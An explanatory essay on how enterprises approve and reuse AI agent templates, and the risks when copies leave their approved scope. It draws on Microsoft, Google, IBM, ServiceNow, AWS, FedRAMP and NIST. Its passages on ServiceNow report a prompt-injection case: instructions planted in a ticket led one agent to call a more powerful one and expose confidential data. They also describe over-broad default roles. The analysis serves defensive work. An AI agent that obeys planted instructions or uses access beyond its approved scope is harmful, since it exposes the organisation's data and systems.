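# Approved AI agent templates and the risk of reusing them outside their approved scope

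## What an approved agent template is and what its approval covers

An AI agent template is a stored set-up that an organisation's staff can deploy many times instead of building each agent from scratch. Some organisations keep libraries of these templates and have a central team review each one before staff may use it. In November, IBM and Microsoft announced Imagine Enterprise, a platform that offers more than 6,000 "AI agents and assets" for customers to adapt, especially in regulated industries (IBM, 2026). Banks also build their own agents. At BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for documenting what a financial firm's agents may do.

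One careful review of an agent template can spare many teams from repeating the same errors. But the reviewers had particular tasks, data and users in mind, and teams can easily reuse the template for different ones, so a library of approved templates can also carry mistakes into new places.

### Terms

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment system, and so can change things outside the conversation. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model that feeds it information, runs its tool calls and applies checks. An agent configuration is the full set of choices that determine how an agent runs: model version, instructions, harness, tools, permissions, data sources and human checks. A template is an agent configuration saved for reuse, usually with some settings left open, and a template library is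 a catalogue from which staff may deploy approved templates.

A deployment is one running agent, with its actual permissions, data, users and purpose. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by at least its model and version, harness, tools, credentials and roles, operating environment, accountable owner, and the time when all of these were in force. A template can settle the model, harness and tools in advance, but the credentials, environment and owner come from whoever deploys it. The same product poses a very different risk with read-only credentials in a test environment than with credentials for live systems.

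An approval is a decision, by an organisation or an outside certifier, that staff may use a configuration under stated conditions. The approved scope is the set of tasks, data, users, permissions and surroundings for which the approvers gave it. Hsu and colleagues offer a formal version, in which the scope of a deployment D is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

Here T is the degree of autonomy, on a scale from an agent that only suggests to one that acts without real-time approval. O is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the stated conditions under which a system should work. In finance, these conditions cover the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The claim that the agent is reliable no longer holds once it operates outside any of these five.

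Out-of-scope reuse means deploying an approved template where at least one condition of its approved scope does not hold. A misconfiguration is a setting that gives an agent more access, or weaker checks, than its use requires or allows. If the template itself contains a misconfiguration, it is a shared fault, meaning a fault in a template or platform that appears in every deployment made from it. Reuse can also create a misconfiguration even if no one changes a setting. For example, access to every supplier's bank details may be right for an agent that serves the accounts department but far too wide once suppliers can talk to the same agent.

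### What the libraries supply

Microsoft's free Agent Library has ten complete agents and seven reusable components. One agent answers staff questions about travel, expenses and other company policies, another tracks requests and approvals, and one component creates and manages IT support tickets. Microsoft says the templates are tested, "production-ready" and follow its security and compliance standards, but it provides them as-is. They come from an in-house advisory team and community contributors. Template names can also mislead. The "Know Your Customer" template gathers account history for sales and support teams, but in banking the phrase refers to the identity checks that the law requires to prevent money laundering.

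IBM's *Prebuilt agents* describes the "ready-to-use templates" in watsonx Orchestrate, the company's platform for running agents. Each catalogue page lists the agent's tools, the other agents it can delegate to, its model, its version and the date it was last revised, so a reviewer could reconstruct much of the configuration. The page also describes the agent's intended task, but gives little guidance on which users or whose data it suits.

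Google Cloud uses the strongest language about approval. Its App Design Center holds templates for cloud applications, including agents, and its documentation includes the sentence "A template is an approved design." Google advertises that templates "remove manual reviews" so that developers can deploy in minutes. Its agent template comes with gateways for incoming and outgoing traffic, authorisation policies, a filter for sensitive data and malicious prompts, and a connection to an example database. Google suggests three uses for it: an analyst's assistant working on sensitive financial data, a customer support agent for a retailer, and a moderator of forum comments. Their tasks, data and users have almost nothing in common, so an approval that covers all three can only be an approval of the infrastructure they share.

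On Google's marketplace for agents from other companies, the label has a different meaning: it is a judgement on a product. Thomas, a Google Cloud vice president, writes in *Enabling the agentic enterprise* (2026) that featured agents earn the designation "Google Cloud Ready - Gemini Enterprise" by passing an evaluation of basic functionality, output accuracy, autonomous execution and enterprise standards. The customer's own administrators then approve or deny each request to deploy an agent and decide who may use it.

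Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365, its system for managing a company's agents, uses the phrase "approved agent templates" to refer to a permission. A user requests an agent, and an administrator approves the request, activates the template, and assigns licences and policies. The details the administrator reviews come closer to an approved scope than any of the supplier's labels do. Microsoft lists the agent's description, connected data sources, custom actions and requested permissions for review before publication, but not the model version.

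"Approved" may mean that a design meets the organization's internal standards, that a product passed its supplier's tests, or that an administrator granted a request. None of these alone establishes that the agent suits a particular job. Microsoft states in its guidance that templates in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, have "the same risks and mitigations as regular agents".

### Prebuilt agents and policy bundles

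Microsoft also uses the word "template" for a reusable set of policies, which an administrator applies to any agent when publishing or activating it. *Create and Apply Governance Templates for Agent Publishing and Activation* calls this a governance template. "Policy bundle" would be a clearer name, because it is not an agent and has no instructions, tools or task. The default bundle covers audit logs, protection against leaks of sensitive data, alerts about unusual activity, and controls on access to the company's document store. Microsoft provides it to make controls consistent across agents. Without it, one administrator may publish an agent with full access to documents and no audit trail, while a colleague puts strict controls on another. Administrators can add policies to the bundle, but Microsoft locks the default ones.

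Unlike a prebuilt agent, a policy bundle is not specific to a task. An organisation can therefore apply it to every agent it has, but the bundle is poor evidence that any one agent is fit for its work. Microsoft says that Agent 365 "wraps agents with governance but doesn't control internal behavior". For example, an audit log would record an agent's mistaken payment only after the money had gone. Some policies also depend on how the agent was built. Microsoft's *Agent templates* says that an administrator can assign certain access policies to an agent that does not sign in through Microsoft's identity service, but that those policies might have no effect while the agent runs.

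### What a user may change after installing

Libraries differ widely in how much of the reviewed configuration they keep fixed. The Agent Library fixes almost none of it. Microsoft tells customers that "every agent is yours after deployment," and they may rewrite the instructions, add data sources and connect new actions. In Agent 365, by contrast, the person creating an agent can mostly choose only a name, an alias and a domain from a permitted list.

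Google Cloud's *Design standard application templates* lets developers configure a template's components but not add or remove any. Developers can also change default values and add roles to service accounts, the identities under which software runs, so an application can gain permissions the reviewers didn't see even though its list of components hasn't changed.

When a library locks something, users can usually still copy it. A "Duplicate and customize" button in Google Cloud's *Build on Google templates* turns a Google template into a new one that the user can keep editing. IBM has a similar "Use as template" action, and the programming interface in IBM's *Create An Agent From A Template* has fields for instructions, tools, collaborating agents, model and knowledge base, which make up most of a configuration. Oracle does not let users edit the parts of its preconfigured agent teams directly,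 but Oracle's *Can I edit a preconfigured agent team?* explains how to duplicate a part, edit the copy and replace the original with it. There are good reasons to allow this, since few people could use a template they couldn't adapt, but approval of the original is not evidence about the parts that changed.

### The invoice template

Suppose a bank approves an agent that answers staff questions about supplier invoices. It has read-only access to one country's invoices and runs on a named model version. Call it the invoice template. The bank then reuses it in three ways:

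- (a) A second department deploys it under the same conditions.
- (b) Another team deploys it for customers who dispute card payments, and gives it permission to issue refunds.
- (c) The first department leaves it exactly as it was, and the supplier replaces the model.

Libraries exist to support reuse (a), which stays inside the approved scope. It changes only the number of deployments. This hardly matters with two deployments, but with two hundred, a fault that the reviewers would have accepted in a single department appears in every deployment at once. A decision that was sensible for one deployment may therefore not be sensible for the whole set.

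Reuse (b) changes the task, the data, the users and the permissions, and the change in permissions is probably the most serious. Hsu and colleagues sort agent actions into twelve classes, mainly by how reversible they are. Reading records is in the first class and has no side effects. Refunds would most naturally fall under moving funds, which they grade as irreversible. Reviewers of the invoice template had no reason to consider how the agent behaves when a customer lies to it to get money.

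In (c), only the model version differs. The cases, together with the links between agents shown in IBM's catalogue, give seven ways for a reuse to leave the approved scope.

| Condition | Invoice template as approved | A reuse outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions about supplier invoices | Disputes over card payments |
| Data | One country's invoices | A second country's invoices, or card records |
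| Users | Bank staff | Customers |
| Permissions | Read-only | Issuing refunds |
| Connected agents | None | A payment agent that acts on its answers |
| Model version | The named version | The supplier's replacement |
| Number of deployments | The few that reviewers had in mind | Hundreds, all with the same faults |

Connected agents are the easiest of these to overlook, because connecting an agent to others need not change its template. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so together they do what none could do alone. A read-only invoice agent could retrieve the data for such a chain while remaining read-only.

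### Extension and drift

Reuse (b) is a deliberate extension, and a reviewer could step in when the team asks for permission to issue refunds. Reuse (c) is drift, which nobody at the bank chose and which can be hard to notice.

This kind of drift is routine. On 27 October 2025, Microsoft retired GPT-4o for most agents in Copilot Studio and made GPT-4.1 the new default, though customers could keep the old model for 30 days by switching on a setting. In 2026, it automatically moved agents from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which customers could delay once, by 30 days. In a notice reposted by the IT firm itelio as *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft told customers that agent configurations and security controls would remain unchanged but responses might vary, and recommended testing business-critical agents on the new model. If the model version is part of the configuration, as defined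 above, then the configuration did change, and an approval that named the old version no longer covered the running agent.

An agent's access can also grow over time. Microsoft describes the access of agents that have their own user identity as persistent and accumulative. Any employee can share a file with such an agent, and the agent may later use it in an answer to someone else. The second department's copy of the invoice template could start well within its scope and exceed it within months just because employees forwarded it emails.

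The standard can also change without updating agents that are already deployed. When an administrator edits one of Microsoft's policy bundles, the change applies to new activations but not to agents already approved. Google's template revisions reach an existing application only when developers redeploy it.

One remedy is to name re-approval triggers in advance. These are changes that end or narrow an existing approval. Hsu and colleagues propose a list that includes a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, new paths of delegation between agents, and any change of model or harness that could alter tested behaviour. Such a list makes extensions fairly easy to catch, but it works for drift only if someone is watching for the change. Hsu and colleagues also mention a blunter alternative, in which the approval expires after a fixed number of days unless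 someone renews it. Some platforms go further and set limits in software on what any agent they host can do.

People disagree about how much reassurance a template library provides. Supporters say that reviewing a template once and reusing it lowers risk, because teams that configure agents on their own make more mistakes than a central team does. Critics say that an error in a popular template is repeated in every deployment made from it. Others, including Hsu and colleagues, argue that every deployment needs its own approval, because the risk depends on what the running agent can access and do.

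## The view that approving once and reusing lowers risk

The argument for template libraries begins with a shortage of good reviewers. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, had this problem early on. According to *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), a study by the think tank ITIF, the programme's central board typically reviewed only three cloud providers a quarter because it lacked the resources for more. A company that lets its staff build agents may have far more to review. At BNY, for example, most of the employees building agents are probably not security specialists.

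Suppose the bank with the invoice template has 400 hours of expert review time and 200 departments that want such an agent. If each department builds its own, the reviewers can give each agent two hours. That is probably enough to read the instructions and the list of permissions, but not to test the agent with hostile invoices or trace everything its tools can reach. If the departments share a template, the reviewers can spend 200 hours on it and still have an hour per department to check that the data, users and permissions match the approved scope. If they fix a fault in the template before release, no department gets it.

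More generally, let a full review cost R, and let it cost r to check that a new deployment is within the approved scope. For n deployments, separate reviews cost nR and a shared template costs R + nr, so the template saves

(n − 1)R − nr.

With many deployments, reusing an approved template saves work as long as the scope check takes clearly less work than a full review. But the check is only quick if the deployments are much alike. As they diverge, the work of checking each one approaches that of a full review, and the saving disappears.

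Supporters also expect shared settings to be easier to maintain. An administrator who finds a fault in one copy of a template knows where to look for it in the other copies, and a copy with unusual settings stands out. With 200 individually built agents, someone has to search for each kind of mistake separately.

All of this could make a library cheaper without making it safer. Whether it is safer depends on what staff would do without it. If the bank would otherwise review every deployment carefully, sharing one review might increase risk. Supporters think it more likely that staff who need an agent would build one themselves, without any review.

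### What people build without review

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described ten common mistakes in agents built with Copilot Studio. The table lists them, with a judgement on whether a template's designers could prevent each one.

| Mistake | What can go wrong | Could a template prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the agent with the whole organisation or large groups | People in unrelated jobs can trigger sensitive actions | No, the deployer chooses the users |
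| Requiring no sign-in | Anyone with the link can use the agent | Yes |
| Sending raw web requests instead of using managed connectors | The requests bypass identity checks and other controls | Yes |
| Letting the agent email outside addresses, or letting the model choose the recipient | An attacker can trick the agent into sending out internal data | Yes |
| Leaving unused agents, connections or actions in place | Old access remains open and nobody watches it | No, this happens after deployment |
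| Running the agent on its author's credentials | Every user gets the author's permissions | Yes |
| Writing passwords or keys into the agent | Anyone who can read the agent's definition can copy them | Yes |
| Connecting tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for this, and not reviewing them | The agent can do more than its purpose requires | Partly |
| Giving the agent no instructions | Users can manipulate it more easily, and it may act unexpectedly | Yes |
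| Leaving the agent without an active owner | Nobody maintains it or answers for it | No, this happens after deployment |

A good template could prevent six of the ten, provided that the deployer doesn't change the relevant settings. Unneeded tools are a mixed case. A reviewer can remove them from the template, but Microsoft lists copying between agents as one of the ways they spread, and a template is a means of copying.

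Most of the mistakes come from ordinary shortcuts. Someone building an agent turns off sign-in for a test and forgets to turn it back on, or pastes in a key while debugging. Microsoft's main example is an imaginary support worker who builds a help desk agent, connects it to a company database and decides that it needs no sign-in because only colleagues will use it. The agent goes live without triggering an alert or being reviewed. Microsoft says that it has more than half of the ten problems, and that agents like it are surprisingly common.

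Microsoft says it observed the ten mistakes in real organisations, but doesn't say how many organisations or agents it examined or how often each mistake appeared. It gives customers 17 search queries for finding the mistakes in their own agents, using a security product that Microsoft sells. The list is good evidence that people make these errors when nobody checks their work. It doesn't show that agents built from templates have fewer of them, because Microsoft didn't compare those agents with others.

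Most of Microsoft's recommended fixes are controls on the whole platform, and a template library is not among them. Administrators can require every agent to have a sign-in, limit how many people an author can share an agent with, and block risky connectors outside development. Copilot Studio also warns authors who turn off sign-in or switch an agent to their own credentials. An organisation could use all of these controls and still let staff build every agent from scratch. The list therefore supports central control of settings more directly than it supports reviewed templates.

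### Type authorization

The US government has a formal procedure, called type authorization, for approving a system once and installing it in many places. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as an official decision to use "identical copies" of a system "in specified environments of operation". NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the procedure.

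The official responsible for developing the system approves it using a single set of documents, which cover its security controls, how well they worked when assessed, and plans to correct any weaknesses. A second official at each site then decides whether to accept the risk of running the system there, based on the same documents and the site's own controls, such as building security and staff screening. An official who accepts the risk does so in writing and may list events that would reopen the decision. NIST's examples are a standard financial system installed at several locations and a standard workstation for a whole organisation.

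The procedure suits copies that use the same software and process the same types of information in the same way. Reuse (a) of the invoice template comes close to this. The second department could rely on the existing review, and its head would sign to accept the risk of running the agent there. Reuse (b), in which the agent handles customers' card disputes, adds new types of information and a new business function. Both are on NIST's list of changes that may call for a new decision. The list also includes an upgraded application, perhaps the nearest equivalent to the replacement model in reuse (c). NIST adds that a listed change matters only if it is likely to affect security or privacy, so someone still has to judge each case.

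### FedRAMP

FedRAMP extends the idea from copies of a system to cloud services with many customers. A provider goes through one security review, and any federal agency can then use the results. Under US law, agencies must presume that the review is adequate, so FedRAMP must set standards high enough that agencies with very different risks can rely on the review.

In June 2026, FedRAMP published new rules that become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules open a new route to certification, FedRAMP 20x, under which providers submit more measurable and reusable evidence. The older route closes to new applicants in June 2027.

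Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, an agency may not demand extra security material from a certified provider unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. But the agency must still approve its own system that uses the provider's service, read the provider's configuration guide, and choose the relevant security settings. It should then read the provider's regular reports to see whether changes to the service affect the risk it accepted. FedRAMP also says that agencies must continue their own monitoring.

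Agencies therefore share the evidence but make their own decisions. If the bank ran its template library this way, a department could not normally make the security team repeat its tests, but would still have to approve its own deployment and check its own settings.

The possible savings are large. In *Cloud Computing* (2026), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that nearly all the agencies with cost estimates for a FedRAMP authorisation put the cost between $69,000 and $400,000. Two small providers also spent between $367,000 and $3 million to upgrade their infrastructure. If ten agencies used the same service and nine avoided the usual agency cost entirely, they would save about $0.6 million to $3.6 million in total. The real figure would be lower, because each agency still has to complete its own approval.

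It is unclear whether agencies have saved money. In January 2024, GAO found that data on actual costs were limited, and that agencies and providers used different methods to estimate them. It warned this would make it hard to tell whether FedRAMP was meeting its goal of reducing costs. The White House budget office has since told agencies to report what they spend. But in mid-2026, FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse each authorisation, so outsiders have lost one way to check for savings.

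Agencies also seem to rely on each other's reviews less than the programme's designers hoped. Dave Hinchman, a director at GAO, told Federal News Network that this part of FedRAMP was not working as well as people would like. He did not think GAO had found the root cause.

FedRAMP's record also complicates the claim that an approved catalogue keeps people away from unreviewed tools. Officials at 15 of the 24 agencies interviewed for GAO's 2026 report had difficulty obtaining authorised services. FedRAMP has authorised less than 1% of commercial cloud services, and some agencies have knowingly accepted the risk of using unauthorised providers. In the 2024 study, nine agencies said they were using unauthorised services even though the budget office requires agencies to use FedRAMP.

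Cost is one reason for the gap. Small companies often can't afford the process, and the US housing department had to restart a purchase after its supplier decided that keeping its authorisation was too expensive. Some officials also found it hard to tell what an authorisation covered, because large providers sell authorised and unauthorised services in the same catalogue. A company's template library could fail in similar ways. If the company is slow to add templates, or has none that suits a job, staff will be tempted to build their own unreviewed agents instead of using the library.

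### The NHS innovator passport

Britain's National Health Service plans to go further than FedRAMP in preventing repeat reviews. In July 2025, the UK government announced an "innovator passport" for medical technology, to be introduced over two years. Once one NHS organisation has assessed a product, others "will not be able to insist on repeated assessments", according to the government's *'Innovator passports' set to accelerate cutting-edge NHS care* (2025). A shared website, MedTech Compass, will let buyers compare products and see the evidence for them.

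The government reasons much as supporters of template libraries do. It wants the NHS to make the most of its "finite assessment resource", and Wes Streeting, then health secretary, complained that hospitals repeatedly ask suppliers for the same data in different formats. ABHI, a health technology trade body, welcomed the plan and also blamed repeated local assessments for slowing the spread of proven products.

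The passport has not yet produced evidence that this works. In July 2025, ABHI described it as in early development. In April 2026, NHS England was still "progressing" it, according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). The government cites results for individual products, such as a wound dressing that cut surgical infections by 38% at one group of hospitals. That result supports adopting the dressing elsewhere, but it doesn't show that hospitals can safely skip their own assessments.

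The dressing is also an easy case, because a hospital in Dorset would buy the same product as one in London. A harder test of the passport would be software that each hospital connects to its own records and adapts to its own procedures.

### Templates that people customise

The main objection to using these precedents is that agent templates are made to be changed. Type authorization assumes identical copies in named environments. A cloud provider with FedRAMP certification still runs the service itself, and its customers mostly choose among settings it offers. But someone who deploys an agent from Microsoft's Agent Library can change almost all of it. Microsoft tells customers to test the agent after deployment with the sample prompts in the template's documentation. Those prompts fit the original task, so they may reveal little about what the agent will do in a new one.

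Supporters can reply that a single review can cover a template even if its settings vary between departments. Reviewers can limit which settings are adjustable and approve every permitted choice in advance. In the invoice template, for example, a department might choose the country, the language and the invoice amount above which the agent refers a question to a person. If the reviewers have tested the template with three countries, a department that picks any of them is still within the approved scope. FedRAMP's configuration guides are an existing example of a shared review that leaves some settings to the customer.

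Approving a template once and reusing it lowers risk only if the reviewers limit the values people can enter as well as the settings. When someone deploys an agent from Microsoft's library, they may have to fill in blanks such as the web address of a document folder. That address can determine which data the agent reads, even though entering it looks like a minor installation step. If the reviewers approve the blank without restricting what may go in it, they have in effect approved every folder that the agent's credentials can open.

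Each added setting also multiplies the number of combinations. Five settings with four options each have 20 options in total but 1,024 combinations. Reviewers can test the options one at a time if the settings don't affect each other. But access to suppliers' bank details and a setting that lets suppliers ask questions might each be safe alone and dangerous together. Reviewers can forbid some combinations, which is manageable for a handful of settings but difficult for dozens.

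The reply is weakest for the changes that users probably want most, because nobody can list every instruction a department might write or every tool it might connect. For these changes, supporters can cite another part of NIST's framework, under which reviewers reassess only the controls that a change affects and reuse earlier results wherever possible. Aviation regulators have a related practice for reusable software, which comes with written conditions for its use in another aircraft. Both methods work only if someone can tell which parts of the original review still hold. That is fairly easy when a company moves a server to a new building but harder with an agent, since one new sentence in its instructions could change how it uses all of its tools.

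A bank could avoid most of these problems by locking everything except a few tested settings. The original review would then remain good evidence for each deployment, and reuse would save experts time. But the template would suit fewer departments, and some of those left out would build their own agents. If the bank unlocks more settings to keep those departments, more deployments will fall outside the approved scope, and if enough do, the library would do more harm than good.

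## The view that shared templates spread faults

Locking a template stops users from breaking it, but it also stops them from repairing a mistake that the reviewers missed. Critics of template libraries make three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- **Copying:** every deployment made from a faulty template has the same fault.
- **Defaults:** suppliers choose settings that make an agent easy to set up, and those settings stay in place when the agent moves to work that needs stricter ones.
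- **Labels:** people who see the word "approved" check less carefully than they otherwise would.

### Copied faults

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Every customer who installed its application for AI agents got the same example agents. In October 2025, the security firm AppOmni told ServiceNow that one of these examples could create records in any table of a customer's system, including those that hold user accounts and administrator rights.

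The application also included ready-made connections for agents from outside the company. These connections used the same secret key in every customer's installation and identified people by email address alone. An outsider with the key could therefore have posed as an employee and used the example agent to take control of the whole system. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but the outsider could have confirmed them without seeing the request.

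Some customers were exposed even though they had never used the agent. AppOmni found that it could run as long as it was switched on, even if the customer had not deployed it to any chat channel. Because every customer had the same key and agent identifier, an attack that worked on one would have worked on others. When companies build their own agents, an attacker has to find each weakness separately.

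No one seems to have exploited the flaw before it became public in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. The case shows that a supplier can copy a serious fault to many organisations at once. It doesn't show that templates have more faults than agents built from scratch, because copying a fault spreads it without changing how likely it was to arise.

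### Amazon's starter toolkit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs customers' agents on a service called Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore's starter toolkit sets up what a new agent needs, including a memory store and a role, which is the set of permissions the agent has while it runs. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the roles the toolkit automatically created covered the customer's whole AWS account, which can hold many agents as well as unrelated software.

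| Resource | What the default role allowed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memories | Reading and changing the memory of any agent in the account | Memories hold conversations with users and shape later answers |
| Code interpreters, where agents run code they have written | Running code in any of them | An interpreter has its own permissions, which may exceed the agent's |
| Container images, the packaged files from which software runs | Downloading any image in the account | Images can contain source code and internal files |
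| Other agents | Starting any of them | An agent with little access can set a more powerful one to work |

An intruder who took over one agent could therefore reach all the others. Unit 42 told AWS about the problem on 17 November 2025. AWS began investigating the next day, asked for more details in December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles were "designed for development and testing purposes".

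That warning in effect sets an approved scope that depends on the agent's surroundings. A developer who tests an agent with the default role and then lets real customers use it has left that scope without changing any settings. Permission to read every agent's memory covers one memory, probably full of invented data, in a test account with one agent, but in a live account it might cover the memories of agents that handle payroll and legal complaints.

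AWS added the warning about this condition only after Unit 42's report. Before then, customers could go outside the approved scope without any notice on that page that it existed.

If the bank had built its invoice template with the toolkit, the reviewers could easily have missed the problem. They would have seen that the agent's invoice tool was read-only, but the agent's role would have let it start any other agent in the account, including one that makes payments.

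Unit 42 showed what the permissions allowed, but it didn't report any real attacks using them or count the organisations that ran live agents with the default role. The case is therefore strong evidence that the default was unsafe for live work, but weaker evidence of how often customers kept it.

### AWS's current defaults

AWS now recommends the newer AgentCore CLI for new projects, but its *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* tells customers not to use that tool's auto-generated policies in production either. The old toolkit was still available in June 2026, and according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit would create a role for any developer who didn't supply one. That month, Torkura (2026) wrote in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that the toolkit's role had all four broad permissions. Torkura is a co-founder of Mitigant, which sells simulated attacks for testing cloud security.

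AWS's documentation includes a narrower sample role for customers to copy. In early December 2026, the sample in *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gave an agent no access to memories, code interpreters or other agents, but it still let the agent download every container image in the account.

AWS does not provide a strict default because the permissions needed to deploy a project depend on its parts, so "there isn't one least-privilege policy that applies to every project". A least-privilege policy gives software only the access it needs. Any supplier of templates faces the same difficulty, because it has to choose settings before knowing how customers will use the templates.

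It doesn't explain the access to container images, though. AWS shows customers how to limit an agent to its own images by putting the agent's name in the policy. The toolkit already uses that name when it names the role, so it could probably have set the limit itself.

Broad defaults also last because an agent with too much access still works, so nothing prompts its developer to narrow them. Developers quickly notice when an agent has too little access, because it fails. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists broad permissions granted "for convenience" among the common mistakes with agents, and rates the risk of not limiting permissions as high. It also warns against adding permissions whenever an agent hits an access error without asking whether the agent should have that access.

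### ServiceNow's defaults

ServiceNow's platform had a similar problem with connected agents. By default, it grouped agents that customers published to the same chat assistant into one team, where they could find and call each other. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that AppOmni had tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents together, one that sorted help desk tickets and one that could edit records. Instructions planted in a ticket led the sorting agent to call the more powerful one, which exposed a confidential ticket to a user who wasn't authorized to see it. This attack, called prompt injection, worked even though ServiceNow's protection against it was switched on.

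Reviewers who looked at the sorting agent alone would have found little wrong with it, because the danger came from a connection that customers often didn't know they had made. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation, much as AWS did. AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different jobs in separate teams and to require a person's approval before agents use powerful tools. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident.

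ServiceNow also turns on some ready-made agents by default. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, it turns on a designated set when a new customer installs a product. When an existing customer upgrades, it also turns on items the customer had installed but never activated, unless an administrator had previously turned them off or changed who may use them.

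The June 2026 list has four agents and 11 multi-step workflows, including one called "Manage alerts autonomously", along with dozens of simpler functions that often just summarise text. Many of these may well be harmless. But an administrator can end up running an agent they have never looked at, so the supplier's default takes the place of the customer's approval.

### What a label is worth

It is harder to show that the word "approved" makes people careless. Supporters of template libraries want staff to check some things less, because the savings come from doing so. If the bank's reviewers have tested the invoice template with hostile invoices, each department can reasonably skip that test. The label does harm only if departments also skip the short check that their own data, users and permissions match the approved scope.

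Some evidence on what labels are worth comes from the early web, when sites displayed seals to show that visitors could trust them. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without two well-known privacy seals, issued by TRUSTe and by BBBOnLine, a Better Business Bureau programme.

He studied about half a million of the most visited websites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs sites offered and scanned for spyware.

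| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The link remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads. Sites with BBBOnLine's seal were less likely to be untrustworthy, but the group included only three untrustworthy sites, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

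Edelman sets out when a seal should raise a visitor's trust. Let s mean that a site has the seal and t that it is trustworthy. The seal is good news only if

P(s | t) > P(s | not t),

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

His explanation is adverse selection: less trustworthy sites were more likely to seek the seal, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked only two certifications in ten years. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, but had a backlog, issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the scheme to new applicants. A company with a template library faces the same choice between a strict review that few templates pass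 and a quick review that gives little assurance.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion after an early version circulated. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

SiteAdvisor marked sites down for things that TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict, such as bundled adware or large volumes of email. Edelman defends the comparison because visitors seemed to treat the seal as a general sign of good practice. If he is right, visitors relied on the seal for something it had never covered, much as a team might rely on a template's approval for more than the infrastructure it covered.

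Adverse selection could affect a public marketplace of agents, where suppliers decide whether to apply for a badge. It seems less likely to affect who writes the templates in a bank's own library, because a central team chooses the templates. But it might affect who uses them, because if using an approved template lets a team skip a full review, the teams with the riskiest plans have the most reason to use one.

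Edelman's study gives little evidence on whether people check less when they see a label, because he measured the sites and not their visitors' behaviour. He does cite research in which merchants with seals on price comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. This suggests that buyers notice and value seals, but it doesn't show that they check less because of them.

The claim about labels is plausible but unproven, because the AgentCore and ServiceNow findings concern settings, not what customers checked. Researchers could test it directly by giving staff the same agent with and without an "approved" label and counting how many look at its permissions before deploying it.

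### Finding a fault once

Supporters of template libraries reply that a shared fault needs to be found and corrected only once, whereas separate faults can stay hidden for years. For example, AppOmni reported the problem with ServiceNow's shared key on 23 October 2025, and by 30 October ServiceNow had changed the key and removed the powerful example agent. ServiceNow's hosted customers didn't have to do anything.

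Popular products also attract researchers. AppOmni had good reason to study software that many large companies use, but outsiders are unlikely to examine an agent that one department built. A template library inside a single company gets less of this scrutiny. Even if 200 departments used the bank's invoice template, outside researchers might not be able to see it, so the bank would have to look for faults itself.

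The reply also depends on the correction reaching the copies. Companies that ran ServiceNow on their own machines had to install an update. In March 2026, AWS (2026) announced a separate fault in its starter toolkit that could have let an outsider insert code while a customer was building an agent. AWS corrected it in a new version, but each affected customer had to upgrade. AppOmni adds that customers' own agents may contain the same risky choices as the example that ServiceNow removed, and deleting the example does not fix those agents.

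The reply answers the claim about copying well, at least where the supplier can update every copy, but it is much weaker on defaults. AWS and ServiceNow responded to reports about their default settings by explaining them in their documentation, and AWS now expects each customer to write a stricter role for live work. Customers therefore have to correct a setting that came from one supplier one by one, which is the kind of repeated effort that templates are supposed to save.

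It also does not help with misplaced trust in a label. If a team deploys the invoice template for card disputes because it is labelled "approved" in the library, the template itself may have no fault to find.

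## The view that every deployment needs its own approval

A template with no faults can still become a dangerous agent, depending on who deploys it and what they connect it to. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that an organisation can approve only individual deployments, not templates. On this view, a review of the template is only one piece of evidence the organisation uses when deciding whether to approve a deployment.

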